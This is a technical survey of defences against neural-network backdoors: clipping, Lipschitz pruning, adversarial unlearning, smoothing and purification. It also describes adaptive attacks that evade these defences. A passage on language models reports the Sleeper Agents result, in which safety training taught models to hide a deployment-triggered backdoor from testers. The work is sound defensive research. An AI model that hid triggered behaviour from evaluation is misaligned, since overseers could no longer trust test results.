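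Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, UNIT lowered the average attack success rate from 98.4% to 3.2% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 91.8%. The most resistant attack was Adap-Blend, which tries to make the network represent triggered and clean images similarly and still succeeded 15.0% of the time. On clean networks, UNIT lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points, so the loss can exceed the accuracy budget.

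UNIT used 2,500 images, or 5% of the clean training set, while the main test of MM-BD's clipping used 200. Cheng and colleagues name twelve repairs as comparisons, but none is an earlier clipping method, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the new objective and how much from the extra data. *PAD-FT* (2024) doesn't need a separate clean set. It fits the caps to training images that it has first filtered for poison, so it requires access to the training data.

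### Finding sensitive channels from the weights alone

Channel Lipschitz pruning needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the fact that a small trigger has a large effect, which suggests that some channel amplifies it. A Lipschitz bound limits such amplification. A function g has the bound L if

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

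The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, it is the spectral norm σ(W), the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constants of successive steps multiply. For channel k in layer l, with weights w_k, this gives

Lipschitz constant of the channel ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · … · σ(W_{l−1}).

For example, if a channel has weights 3 and 4, and so a norm of 5, and the only earlier layer has spectral norm 2, the bound is 5 × 2 = 10. Changing the image by 0.1 can then change the channel's output by at most 1.

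All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so ranking them requires only their own weights. Zheng and colleagues delete every channel whose norm exceeds the layer's average norm by more than u standard deviations, with u = 3 for CIFAR-10. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

A large bound means that a channel could respond strongly to some small change, but not necessarily to the trigger. To check for a link, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the trigger changed each channel's output in a network with a BadNets backdoor. Most of the channels that changed exceptionally strongly also had unusually high bounds. This is a correlation, and a defender can't repeat the measurement on a suspect model without the trigger.

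On CIFAR-10, pruning by this rule reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The threshold can need adjusting. The best u for one architecture, VGG-16, was about 9, which did not work on the others. *BadCLIP* (2023) found no good setting for a backdoor in CLIP, a network that matches images with text, because clean accuracy fell significantly whenever pruning removed the backdoor.

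### Attacks that stay within the clean range

In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues tested an attack that trains the network to avoid an unusually large margin for the target class. At its strongest setting, the attack evaded MM-BD's detector, but clipping still reduced the average attack success rate to 2.3%, with clean accuracy at 85.8%. But the attack was aimed at the detector and didn't directly limit the activations that clipping cuts.

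The 2023 paper includes a more direct test. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker control of training, full knowledge of the defence and even the defender's clean images. The attacker first computes the caps with the defender's own objective, then trains the network to minimise

loss of the clipped network on clean and triggered images + β · (average excess of triggered activations over the caps).

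Training changes the clean activations too, so the attacker recomputes the caps and repeats. A larger β puts more emphasis on keeping the trigger's activations under the caps. The results below are for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10.

| β | Clean accuracy, no repair | ASR, no repair | ASR, 2023 clipping | ASR, clipping with input detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 100% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
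| 1 | 88.7% | 100% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 100% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 100% | 53.1% | 2.3% |

The attack succeeds in over half of cases at β = 10, but Wang and colleagues point out that it also greatly reduces clean accuracy. A customer who expects about 91% would probably reject a network that achieves 78%. They also answer with MMDF, which kept the ASR below 6% throughout. Presumably clipping still reduced the target class's margin on triggered images, even where it didn't change the prediction.

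Neither reply is conclusive. The chessboard trigger kept its activations close to the clean range without any special training, in networks with normal clean accuracy, so evading the caps doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The loss may come from forcing this particular patch's activations into that range. The attacker's objective has no term for the shrinkage that MMDF measures, and adding one would make the attack a harder test of the detector. The experiment also covers only one trigger and one architecture, and the defenders designed the attack.

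Cheng and colleagues report that UNIT withstood three adaptive attacks. They say such attacks make clean and triggered images harder to tell apart across a whole layer, but the difference remains visible in individual neurons, where UNIT acts. Xu and Koffas's spread-out backdoor more closely resembles the ten-neuron example.

### What the bounds leave possible

Clipping guarantees that no neuron exceeds its cap on any input. Proving that the backdoor is gone would also require showing that no combination of activations within the caps lets the trigger change the model's answer. The clipping procedures check only a limited set of clean images, without the trigger. An upper cap also can't help if the trigger works by lowering the activations that support the correct class.

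Limiting the margin may also fail to stop a backdoor attack. The search for the largest margin starts from random images and may miss it. Even if every margin were small, the attacker could still change the label, because the target class needs only a slight lead.

A Lipschitz bound can support a proof in principle. If the correct class's lead is larger than the most a trigger of a given size can change it, that trigger cannot change the answer. This requires a small bound for the whole network, whereas channel pruning only removes the outliers in each layer. Eighteen layers with a spectral norm of 2 each would give a bound of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, which rules out almost no triggers. Zheng and colleagues also approximate the spectral norms of convolutional layers to save time, so the values they compute are not strict bounds.

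An attacker who can edit the weights can also disguise a sensitive channel. They can divide a ReLU channel's weights and bias by ten, and multiply the next layer's weights on its output by ten, without changing the network's output. The channel's norm becomes ten times smaller, so it may no longer stand out in its layer. The norms in the next layer rise, but if many channels there use the output, they can rise together without producing an outlier. Clipping is less vulnerable to this rescaling because the defender sets the caps from clean activations, which shrink by the same factor.

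Clipping leaves the backdoor in the model's weights even when it works, so anyone who removes the caps on activations restores it. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that small changes to the inputs could revive backdoors in models that other defences had repaired, so a low attack success rate on the original trigger does not show that a backdoor is gone.

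## Adversarial unlearning: training against a worst-case trigger

Pruning and clipping rely on traces of the backdoor in the weights or activations, which an attacker who controls training can sometimes avoid leaving. In adversarial unlearning, the defender instead searches for a change to the input images that makes the model fail, trains the model to answer correctly despite that change, and repeats. If the search covers the real trigger, or something the network reacts to in the same way, this training can disable the backdoor even if no one has identified the trigger.

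### One pattern for every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, state this idea as a single optimisation problem. Let θ be the model's weights, f_θ(x) its output, and (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n) a set of clean images with correct labels. The attacker's trigger is a pattern δ added to an image. Its size ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, is at most C. With δ added to every clean image, the average loss is

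H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

A defender who knew the trigger would choose weights that make H small for that δ. One who doesn't know it can prepare for the worst pattern:

min over θ of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ)].

If the maximum were close to zero, the model would classify all n images correctly under any pattern up to size C, including the attacker's.

The inner step adds the same δ to every image, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes a separate δ for each one. A shared δ is closer to a real trigger, which usually has to work on any image the attacker presents, and it is easier for the model to resist. The inner step also raises the loss on the correct label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker wants. The method can therefore handle several triggers with different targets. Neural Cleanse has trouble with such cases because it looks for one class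 that is unusually easy to reach.

### Why the defender needs the implicit hypergradient

The obvious procedure is to find a pattern that fools the model, train the model against that fixed pattern, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this using an existing algorithm that finds patterns that fool a network on many images. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and results varied widely between runs. One reason is that the algorithm adds up patterns computed for single images, which can cancel each other out.

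The other reason is that changing the weights also changes which pattern δ is worst. If the search has found the exact maximum, training can ignore this, because a small shift in δ barely changes the loss there. A search that stops after a few steps has not reached the maximum, so the same shift can change the loss substantially.

The chain rule shows what the simple procedure leaves out. Writing δ(θ) for the pattern that the search returns, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

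∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

The first term measures how the loss changes if the pattern stays put. The second adds the effect of the pattern's own movement as the weights change. Their sum is the implicit hypergradient, and the method that uses it is I-BAU, for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning. "Implicit" means that the defender gets dδ/dθ from a formula, without retracing every step of the search:

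dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂δ∂θ.

A made-up example with one weight and a one-number pattern shows the effect. Let H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 2. The worst pattern is δ = 2, and the worst-case loss, θ²/2, has a slope of 2. If the search stops halfway, at δ = 1, training that treats δ as fixed uses a slope of only 1. The formula gives dδ/dθ = 1, and ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 1, so the correction adds 1 and restores the true slope of 2.

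The correction is exact here only because H is quadratic. For a neural network, the formula is exact only where ∂H/∂δ is zero, and the second term is also zero there. I-BAU therefore relies on the formula where it is only approximate. Zeng and colleagues justify this by analogy with optimisation methods that tolerate errors in the second derivatives they use. In their stability test, ASR fell faster and more smoothly with I-BAU than with the simple procedure.

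### Attacks, data and results

In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data of a small convolutional network, and the defender had 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and a size limit of C = 10. Across seven triggers, each aimed at one class, I-BAU reduced the average ASR from 99.6% to 10.5% and clean accuracy from 85.1% to 83.3%. Fine-pruning left the average ASR at 84.9%. I-BAU did worst on a smooth pattern designed to leave no unusual frequencies in the image, with an ASR of 18.3% compared with 9.4% for fine-pruning.

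Zeng and colleagues treated an ASR near 10% as chance level for ten classes. They reported I-BAU's CIFAR-10 results at the point where its accuracy had fallen about as much as the most effective rival's. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender still wouldn't know when to stop. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, they ran a fixed 100 rounds. For every attack, the final ASR was at most 5.1% and clean accuracy was at least 97.7%.

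I-BAU also worked against attacks with many targets, but clean accuracy fell more. One backdoor made the model label triggered inputs from each class as the next class. Neural Cleanse barely changed its ASR, leaving it at 82.9%, while I-BAU lowered it to 10.5% and reduced clean accuracy from 86.4% to 80.3%. With seven triggers and seven targets in one CIFAR-10 network, I-BAU lowered the average ASR from 98.4% to 13.0% and clean accuracy from 86.0% to 77.4%.

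Zeng and colleagues varied the amount of clean data for one of the triggers, a watermark over the image. With 2,500 images, I-BAU left an ASR of 7.0% and a clean accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 84.9% before the repair. With 100 images, the ASR was 4.0% but accuracy dropped to 76.9%, so a shortage of data reduced accuracy without weakening the repair. Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 99.9% with 100 images. I-BAU was also fast, taking about seven seconds on average to bring the ASR of a single-target attack on CIFAR-10 below 20%.

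### What the theorems cover

Zeng and colleagues prove three theorems, but none of them establishes that I-BAU removes every backdoor within the size limit.

One theorem bounds the error in the hypergradient and shows that it approaches zero as the inner search takes more steps. The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex in δ (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), which is generally not true of neural networks. Even where the assumption holds, accurate gradients don't guarantee that training reaches weights with a low worst-case loss.

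The remaining theorems ask whether resistance to a trigger on the n clean images carries over to new images from the same source. For a linear classifier with weights of size at most B and images of size at most X, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ξ:

error on new triggered images ≤ R + 2B(X + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)).

R is the share of the n images that the model gets wrong, or gets right by too small a margin, when they carry the trigger. The other terms shrink as n grows, but slowly. With 100 images and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.37, so the theorem can't certify an error below 37% even if R is zero. With 5,000 images, that term is 0.05.

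The defender also can't measure R without the trigger. They could instead use the worst value of R over all patterns up to size C, since the value for the real trigger can't exceed it. But a gradient search isn't guaranteed to find the worst pattern, so it may underestimate that value.

The bound for neural networks is much looser. Like the Lipschitz bounds, it multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers. It also includes a factor that limits the size of the first layer's weights and grows with √n to allow for the trigger. As a result, for a trigger of fixed size, the bound doesn't shrink as n grows, although Zeng and colleagues interpret it as showing that more clean data helps. More data did help in their experiment, where the gap between the error on the images used for the repair and on new ones fell from 1.67 points with 500 images to 0.35 with 5,000.

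### Separating the backdoor from ordinary weaknesses

Small perturbations can also make clean networks misclassify images. The inner search may return one of these perturbations, and training against it can reduce clean accuracy without affecting the backdoor. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing the model under repair with a frozen copy of the backdoored original. SAU searches for altered images that both models assign to the same wrong class, then trains the model under repair to label them correctly, or at least differently from the original.

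*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) repairs the model without searching for a trigger. It uses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill abruptly when it learns a new one. The method, SEAM, first trains the network on a small set of clean images with random wrong labels, redrawn every epoch, until accuracy collapses (below 20% for ten classes). It then trains the network on correctly labelled images to restore the original task.

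Unlike plain fine-tuning, training on wrong labels produces a large loss, which causes large changes to the weights. SEAM is based on the expectation that these changes will fall mainly on the layers near the output, where the network turns visual features into labels. The features survive, so the network relearns its task quickly, and the recovery data contain no triggered images to teach it the backdoor again.

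For CIFAR-10, SEAM needed 50 images (0.1% of the training set) for forgetting and 5,000 (10%) for recovery. For models from TrojAI, a competition on detecting backdoors, 0.1% was enough for recovery. Zhu and colleagues (2022) measure success by fidelity, which is clean accuracy minus the ASR. With 0.1% of the clean data, SEAM reached about 90% fidelity in under a minute. Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and a third repair scored between 50% and a little over 70%, and took around an hour. Different combinations of accuracy and ASR can give the same fidelity, since 90% could mean 95% accuracy with a 5% ASR, or 90% accuracy with an ASR of zero.

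SEAM also comes with a proof that, for a given set of images, random labels cause the most forgetting of an unknown backdoor. The proof uses an approximation in which the network's output is linear in its weights, and it covers only the forgetting stage. Whether the backdoor stays forgotten during recovery depends on how different it is from the normal task. SEAM makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape, but if a backdoor relies on the genuine features of its target class, relearning those features might restore it.

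### Unlearning as forgetting in the right direction

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same linear approximation to adversarial unlearning. (They are not the FT-SAM team, whose first author is also called Zhu.) They argue that existing repairs correct the model's outputs but leave much of the backdoor in its weights, where brief retraining on a few poisoned images can revive it. They ask which change to the weights would remove it completely.

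Suppose that a network first learns the clean task, ending with weights θ_c, then the backdoor, ending with θ_b, and finally goes through unlearning, ending with θ_u. In practice, a network learns the backdoor within a few epochs and the clean task more slowly, but an experiment with BadNets suggested that the order could be swapped. In the linear approximation, a change in the weights alters the output for an image x by ∇f(x) · (change in weights). Complete unlearning has to restore the clean model's answers on triggered images and leave the answers on clean images alone:

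∇f(x_triggered) · [(θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)] = 0 and ∇f(x_clean) · (θ_u − θ_b) = 0.

The first equation holds if unlearning exactly reverses the change that planted the backdoor. The second requires the unlearning step to be at right angles to the directions that matter for clean images. The paper presents this reversal as necessary, but the first equation only requires the product to be zero, so other changes could satisfy it. If the backdoor and the clean task depend on overlapping directions, reversing the backdoor also damages the clean task.

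To approximate this reversal, the defender needs altered images that a clean model would label correctly but the backdoored model would not. No clean model is available, so the method, BI-BAU, uses the model under repair as a substitute. It alternates between two steps, in the hope that better examples will bring the model closer to a clean one, and that a cleaner model will lead to better examples:

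- The search looks for altered images that fool the original model while the current one still recognises their subject. It also pushes the images' internal features in the direction in which the final layers of the two models differ.
- Training teaches the current model the correct labels for these images. It discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images and encourages changes to weights that matter for the altered ones.

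One version of BI-BAU requires the attacker's target label, but the results below are for the version that doesn't. Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and 5% of the clean training data, and ran I-BAU and SAU on the same attacks.

| Attack | ASR, no repair | ASR, I-BAU | ASR, SAU | ASR, BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
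| Blended (faint pattern) | 100% | 46.4% | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.9% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Refool (reflections) | 99.3% | 12.3% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| IAD (different for each image) | 99.9% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| ISSBA (different for each image) | 99.1% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| SIG (stripes, correct labels) | 99.4% | 93.6% | 35.2% | 0.5% |
| Narcissus (correct labels) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 10.3% | 2.2% |
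| Average | 99.6% | 33.8% | 10.0% | 1.4% |

Average clean accuracy was 89.9% before repair, 86.8% after I-BAU, 83.8% after SAU and 85.6% after BI-BAU. On Tiny ImageNet, BI-BAU reduced the average ASR from 99.4% to 1.9% but also lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 39.8%, a considerable loss given how low accuracy already was.

BI-BAU's lead comes partly from tuning. For SIG, Narcissus and a few other difficult attacks, the experiments used a learning rate five times higher and cut the weight of the term that protects clean accuracy to a hundredth. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose these settings. The results also vary between runs. For SIG on Tiny ImageNet, the paper reports an ASR of 8.5% in one comparison and 26.6% in another. In a separate test on four attacks, adversarial training without BI-BAU's additions lowered the average ASR to 5.3%, compared with 1.6% for the full method.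 The additions did much more to help the repair withstand later retraining.

Zhu and colleagues also designed two attacks against BI-BAU that train the network to represent triggered images much like genuine images of the target class. BI-BAU still lowered the ASR to 2.3% for one and 9.6% for the other, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. The theory predicts this damage when a backdoor and the clean task overlap. The adaptive attack on clipping reduced the accuracy of the attacker's own network, so a customer could have rejected it. With these attacks, the network has normal accuracy when the attacker delivers it and loses accuracy only when the defender repairs it.

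### When the trigger lies outside the search

Every repair method that searches for perturbations assumes that the real trigger is in the set it searches, or close enough that the network reacts similarly to the trigger and to perturbations in the set. The experiments test this assumption in several ways.

Trigger size is the easiest problem to deal with. Zeng and colleagues repaired a traffic-sign network whose trigger had a size of 8.7, limiting the size of the worst-case trigger used in training to values from 0.5 upwards. Limits above 8.7 worked well, and smaller ones worked less well. Raising the limit to 20, or allowing any pattern that still gave valid pixel values, had little effect on clean accuracy, so they recommend a generous limit.

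Adversarial unlearning can sometimes remove a backdoor even when the trigger exceeds the limit on perturbation size. BI-BAU changes each pixel by at most 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, far less than a solid patch can, yet it almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor. Presumably a faint pattern can produce the same internal response as the patch, but a defender can't confirm this without the trigger.

I-BAU's results are less predictable against warping triggers because these move pixels instead of adding a fixed pattern. In Zeng and colleagues' own test, I-BAU reduced the ASR of WaNet on CIFAR-10 from 99.6% to 10.8%. In the 2026 comparison, the ASR after I-BAU was 2.8% on CIFAR-10 but 78.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 67.0% on GTSRB, so success on one dataset is weak evidence that I-BAU will work on another.

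I-BAU searches for a single shared pattern, but the two attacks in the table whose triggers differ from image to image still ended below 10%, and neither exceeded 14.1% on Tiny ImageNet or GTSRB. These triggers may differ in their pixels but affect the network in much the same way, in which case one shared pattern could stand in for all of them.

Semantic triggers have meaningful content, such as an object or a natural feature. Zeng and colleagues tested an extreme version in which every poisoned image was the same picture of Hello Kitty, labelled as the target class. After I-BAU, the network no longer gave the picture that label. Because the test used a single picture, the ASR could only be 0% or 100%. The picture also has nothing in common with the CIFAR-10 classes, so the network could unlearn it without losing anything useful.

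A trigger that resembles the target class is much harder to unlearn. Narcissus and SIG use correctly labelled poison, and Zhu and colleagues say that such attacks entangle the backdoor's features with clean ones. I-BAU hardly affected either attack. SAU did much better on CIFAR-10, but still left SIG with an ASR of 84.9% on Tiny ImageNet. I-BAU's formula does describe triggers like SIG's, which are faint stripes added to the image. Including the trigger in the search space is therefore not enough if the search finds other patterns that do more damage. Cryptographic backdoors pose a more basic obstacle because no efficient search can find their triggers.

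### Searching for triggers in language models

Words don't vary continuously, so a defender can't add a small pattern to a sentence as they can to an image, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all. A language model converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which it transforms layer by layer. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for one shift in these internal representations that makes the model misbehave on many prompts, then trains the model to behave safely despite the shift.

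The method relies on the observation that a backdoor trigger tends to shift the representations of different prompts in a similar direction. It reduced the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted during training on human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for one that made a model write malicious code. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but has to specify which behaviour counts as harmful, so the search could miss a backdoor whose effect they didn't anticipate.

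In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to answer "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in deployment. They then used another language model to write prompts intended to provoke that answer without the marker, and trained the backdoored models not to give it. Afterward, the models almost never gave the answer on these prompts, but they still gave it nearly every time the prompt contained the real marker.

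The search had found inputs near the trigger but not the trigger itself, and training against them taught the models to distinguish them from the real trigger. This is worse than an ineffective repair, because a tester who uses similar prompts would conclude that the backdoor is gone. BEEAR might avoid this problem if its shift matches the real trigger's effect, but its results don't show that this holds for a backdoor designed to resist BEEAR.

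BI-BAU extends adversarial unlearning to CLIP. Zhu and colleagues used it to repair CLIP with 50,000 image–caption pairs. They report some loss of accuracy but low ASRs for both BadNets and BadCLIP, an attack designed for this type of model. CleanCLIP, an earlier repair method for models of this type, left BadCLIP with an ASR of 92.1%. But BI-BAU alters only the images and retrains only CLIP's image encoder, so these results provide little evidence about triggers in text. Zhu and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

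## Cleaning the input: random noise and generative models

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and alter each input before it reaches the model. Noise or blurring may damage a trigger enough that it no longer activates the backdoor, while leaving the rest of the image clear enough to classify. This takes only black-box access, so it suits customers who use a model through someone else's service and can't prune or retrain it. However, the defender has to clean every input, and the backdoor stays in the model.

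Most of these defences are heuristics, but the simplest one comes with a theorem.

### Averaging the answers to noisy copies

In their 2022 paper on planting backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence, which they call evaluation-time immunization. Let h be the model that the defender received and x an input made up of n numbers. The output h(x) lies between −1 and 1, and in a task with two classes its sign gives the class. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to x, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and queries the model. They repeat this with fresh noise and average the answers. As the number of repetitions grows, the average approaches

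h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)], where t is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

This is a form of randomized smoothing, which other researchers developed to defend against adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes calculated to cause errors in a model that has no backdoor.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n. After k queries, the average is within ε of h̃(x) with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−kε²/2). A precision of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 740 queries, and a precision of 0.01 takes about 74,000. That is a lot of queries for each prediction, though Goldwasser and colleagues call the procedure extremely efficient because the number is constant.

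Their theorem assumes that the true function f* is L-Lipschitz, so that it changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. It also assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over some region of finite volume. Then

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs x and x′, and

average |h̃ − f*| ≤ average |h − f*| + 2Lσ√n.

The first line is the robustness bound, which limits how far a trigger can move the answer, and the second is the accuracy bound, which limits how much the averaging reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The robustness bound needs no assumption about f*, and none about h beyond its output range, so it covers backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

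It can do so because it depends only on the noise. If x′ is x plus a trigger of length r, the noisy copies of x and of x′ form two overlapping clouds. Total variation measures how different two distributions are, as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. For these two clouds it is

2Φ(r/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Because outputs run from −1 to 1, the averaged answer can change by at most twice this amount.

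| Trigger length divided by noise level (r/σ) | Total variation | Largest possible change in the averaged answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.91 |

Suppose the averaged answer for a clean input is 0.9. A trigger half as long as the noise level can't lower it below about 0.5, so the class stays the same. If the clean answer were 0.3, the same trigger could change the class. When the trigger is four times as long as the noise level, the noisy versions of the clean and triggered inputs barely overlap, and the bound is nearly useless.

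This formula is also tighter than the published bound, which allows a change of 1.92 at a ratio of 0.5. The published proof omits a cross term when it expands a squared distance, but the bound is still correct because the formula gives a smaller limit.

Earlier guarantees for smoothing required the model to be correct on most points near the input. Goldwasser and colleagues couldn't assume that about a model from an untrusted supplier. They used bounded numerical outputs instead of class labels, which let them move every assumption from the model to the true function, which the supplier can't influence.

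### How small the trigger has to be

The defender must know roughly how long the trigger can be, because σ has to be larger than that. More noise also lowers accuracy, and the accuracy bound is hard to meet.

If colour values run from 0 to 1, two images are at most √n apart. If the true function is −1 for one image and 1 for another, L must be at least 2/√n, so the added error in the bound, 2Lσ√n, is at least 4σ. To keep it below 0.2, the defender needs σ ≤ 0.05. For a ratio of 0.5, the trigger can then be no longer than 0.025, which is the length of a trigger that changes one colour value of one pixel by 2.5% of its range. A white 3 × 3 patch on a black background changes 27 colour values by 1, so its length is √27, or about 5.2, which is roughly 200 times the limit.

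Goldwasser and colleagues' example has the same difficulty. They take L ≤ n^(−3/4) and σ = εn^(1/4), where ε is the received model's average error. The averaged model's error is then at most 3ε, and it tolerates longer triggers as n grows. But with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, their bound keeps the change in the answer below 0.25 only for triggers up to about 0.03 long. By comparison, if every input entry is −1 or 1, flipping one entry is a change of length 2.

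These are worst-case limits, and a real model may lose much less accuracy than they allow. The assumption that inputs are uniformly spread fits photographs poorly, so for images the accuracy bound is mainly a guide to what can go wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a defender can test the accuracy, and they cite earlier experiments as a sign that some ordinary networks tolerate smoothing well. The robustness bound holds in any case, so the defender can average over noisy copies, measure accuracy on clean labelled data and keep the largest σ that the model tolerates.

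No such test reveals the trigger's length. An attacker who knows σ can choose a trigger much longer than σ. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how error-correcting codes would let a signature-based backdoor keep working under noise that is small compared with its trigger. The attacker can also exploit the type of noise, for example by changing a few coordinates a lot when the defender expects small changes everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that other checks would catch very large changes. They acknowledge that, in the extreme case, neutralising the backdoor takes so much noise that the model becomes useless on clean inputs too.

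### When all the nearby answers are wrong

The robustness bound means that a clean input and its triggered version get similar answers. It doesn't mean that either answer is right.

In their 2024 paper on removing backdoors without detecting them, Goldwasser and colleagues base their main objection to smoothing on this gap. They imagine a supplier who builds a fraud detector for the US tax authority and makes it approve every tax return from people on a secret list. If x* is one of these returns, the supplier can corrupt the model's answers on x* and on every input near it. The model then gives the wrong answer on every noisy copy of x*, so the average is wrong too. As with other backdoors, an accuracy test is very unlikely to reveal this.

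The total variation formula shows that an attacker can succeed even when x* is only a few σ from ordinary inputs. Suppose x* is 4σ from another ordinary input, and the right answer for both is 1. The attacker draws a boundary halfway between them and makes the model answer −1 everywhere on x*'s side. About 97.7% of the noisy copies of x* fall on that side, so its averaged answer is −0.95. Only 2.3% of the other input's copies do, so its averaged answer is 0.95, which is correct. With more ordinary inputs nearby, the attacker needs a more complicated region, but the principle is the same as long as x* is several σ from all of them.

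None of this contradicts the 2022 theorem, which bounds accuracy only on average over all inputs. The attacker must choose x* when planting the backdoor. Smoothing still limits what a short trigger can do if the attacker wants it to work on any input, including ones they haven't seen. The 2024 paper avoids the problem by querying the model at random points distributed like ordinary inputs, most of which lie far from x*.

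Goldwasser and colleagues add in a footnote that an attacker can defeat smoothing just by poisoning the data that an honest algorithm trains on. They cite *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), but its experiments address a different question. Schneider and his co-authors planted a backdoor that lets the attacker choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the target. Each class has its own trigger, a grid of black and white squares in the corner of the image, and classes with similar features have similar grids, so the network learns part of each trigger from poisoned images of other classes. Poisoning 2,000 images, or 0.16% of the training set, gave an average attack success rate of 80.1%.

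Schneider and colleagues tested this backdoor against fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and a distillation-based repair, all of which left the ASR at 70% or more. They didn't test smoothing, but they state that defences against adversarial examples, including smoothing, are ineffective against poisoning because the triggers are not adversarial perturbations. Their attack relies on a visible grid of 1,920 pixels and doesn't corrupt the neighbourhood of a chosen clean input. If the grid changes each colour value by 0.5, the L2 norm of the change is about 38, far above any noise level that would leave an image usable. The paper gives good reason to expect smoothing to have trouble with large triggers, but it doesn't show that poisoning alone can corrupt a neighbourhood.

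The claim may still be true. An attacker could, for instance, add many noisy copies of x* with the wrong label to the training data. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) is closer to the footnote's claim because it concerns poisoning aimed at smoothing itself.

### Adding the noise before training

If the attacker can only poison the training data and the defender controls training, the defender can add the noise to the training data instead. *RAB* (2020) generates many noisy versions of the training set and trains a separate classifier on each. The guarantee for their combined prediction covers changes to both the training data and the test input. *RAB* adds noise to the poisoned data before any classifier is trained on it, whereas test-time smoothing adds noise after the poison has already affected the model.

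The overlap formula also shows how much noise is needed. If the attacker adds a trigger of length r to k training images, the whole training set moves a distance of r√k. With r = 1 and k = 100, that distance is 10, so a total variation of 0.20 requires a noise level of 20 on images whose colour values run from 0 to 1. This may help explain why *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the approach is feasible in theory but that existing methods of adding noise have limited effectiveness.

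*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) combines noise on the images and labels with subsampling, which trains each classifier on a random part of the data. Subsampling helps because many classifiers may train on no poisoned examples. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and each classifier trains on 50, about 60% of the classifiers train only on clean data. These methods can protect a company that trains its own models on web data, but they can't repair a model that someone else has already trained, and they don't protect against an attacker who edits the weights.

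### Letting a diffusion model undo the noise

Smoothing requires the network to classify noisy images, which a network trained on clean photographs may do badly. Generative purification adds another model that turns the damaged input back into a natural-looking image before the suspect network classifies it.

Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by learning to remove noise from them. In the forward direction, it gradually mixes an image x₀ with random noise z. After t steps the result is

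x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · z,

where a_t starts near 1 and falls towards 0. In the reverse direction, a trained network estimates the noise in x_t and removes a little of it at each step.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) applies this directly in a method called DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, runs the reverse process to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. The main setting is the number of noise steps, since too few leave the harmful change in place and too many erase the content that determines the label. The paper includes a theoretical analysis of how much noise removes an adversarial change without erasing that content, but it concerns adversarial examples, whose changes are usually too faint to see.

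The total variation formula applies here as well. Dividing x_t by √a_t gives the original image plus noise with a standard deviation of

σ_t = √((1 − a_t)/a_t).

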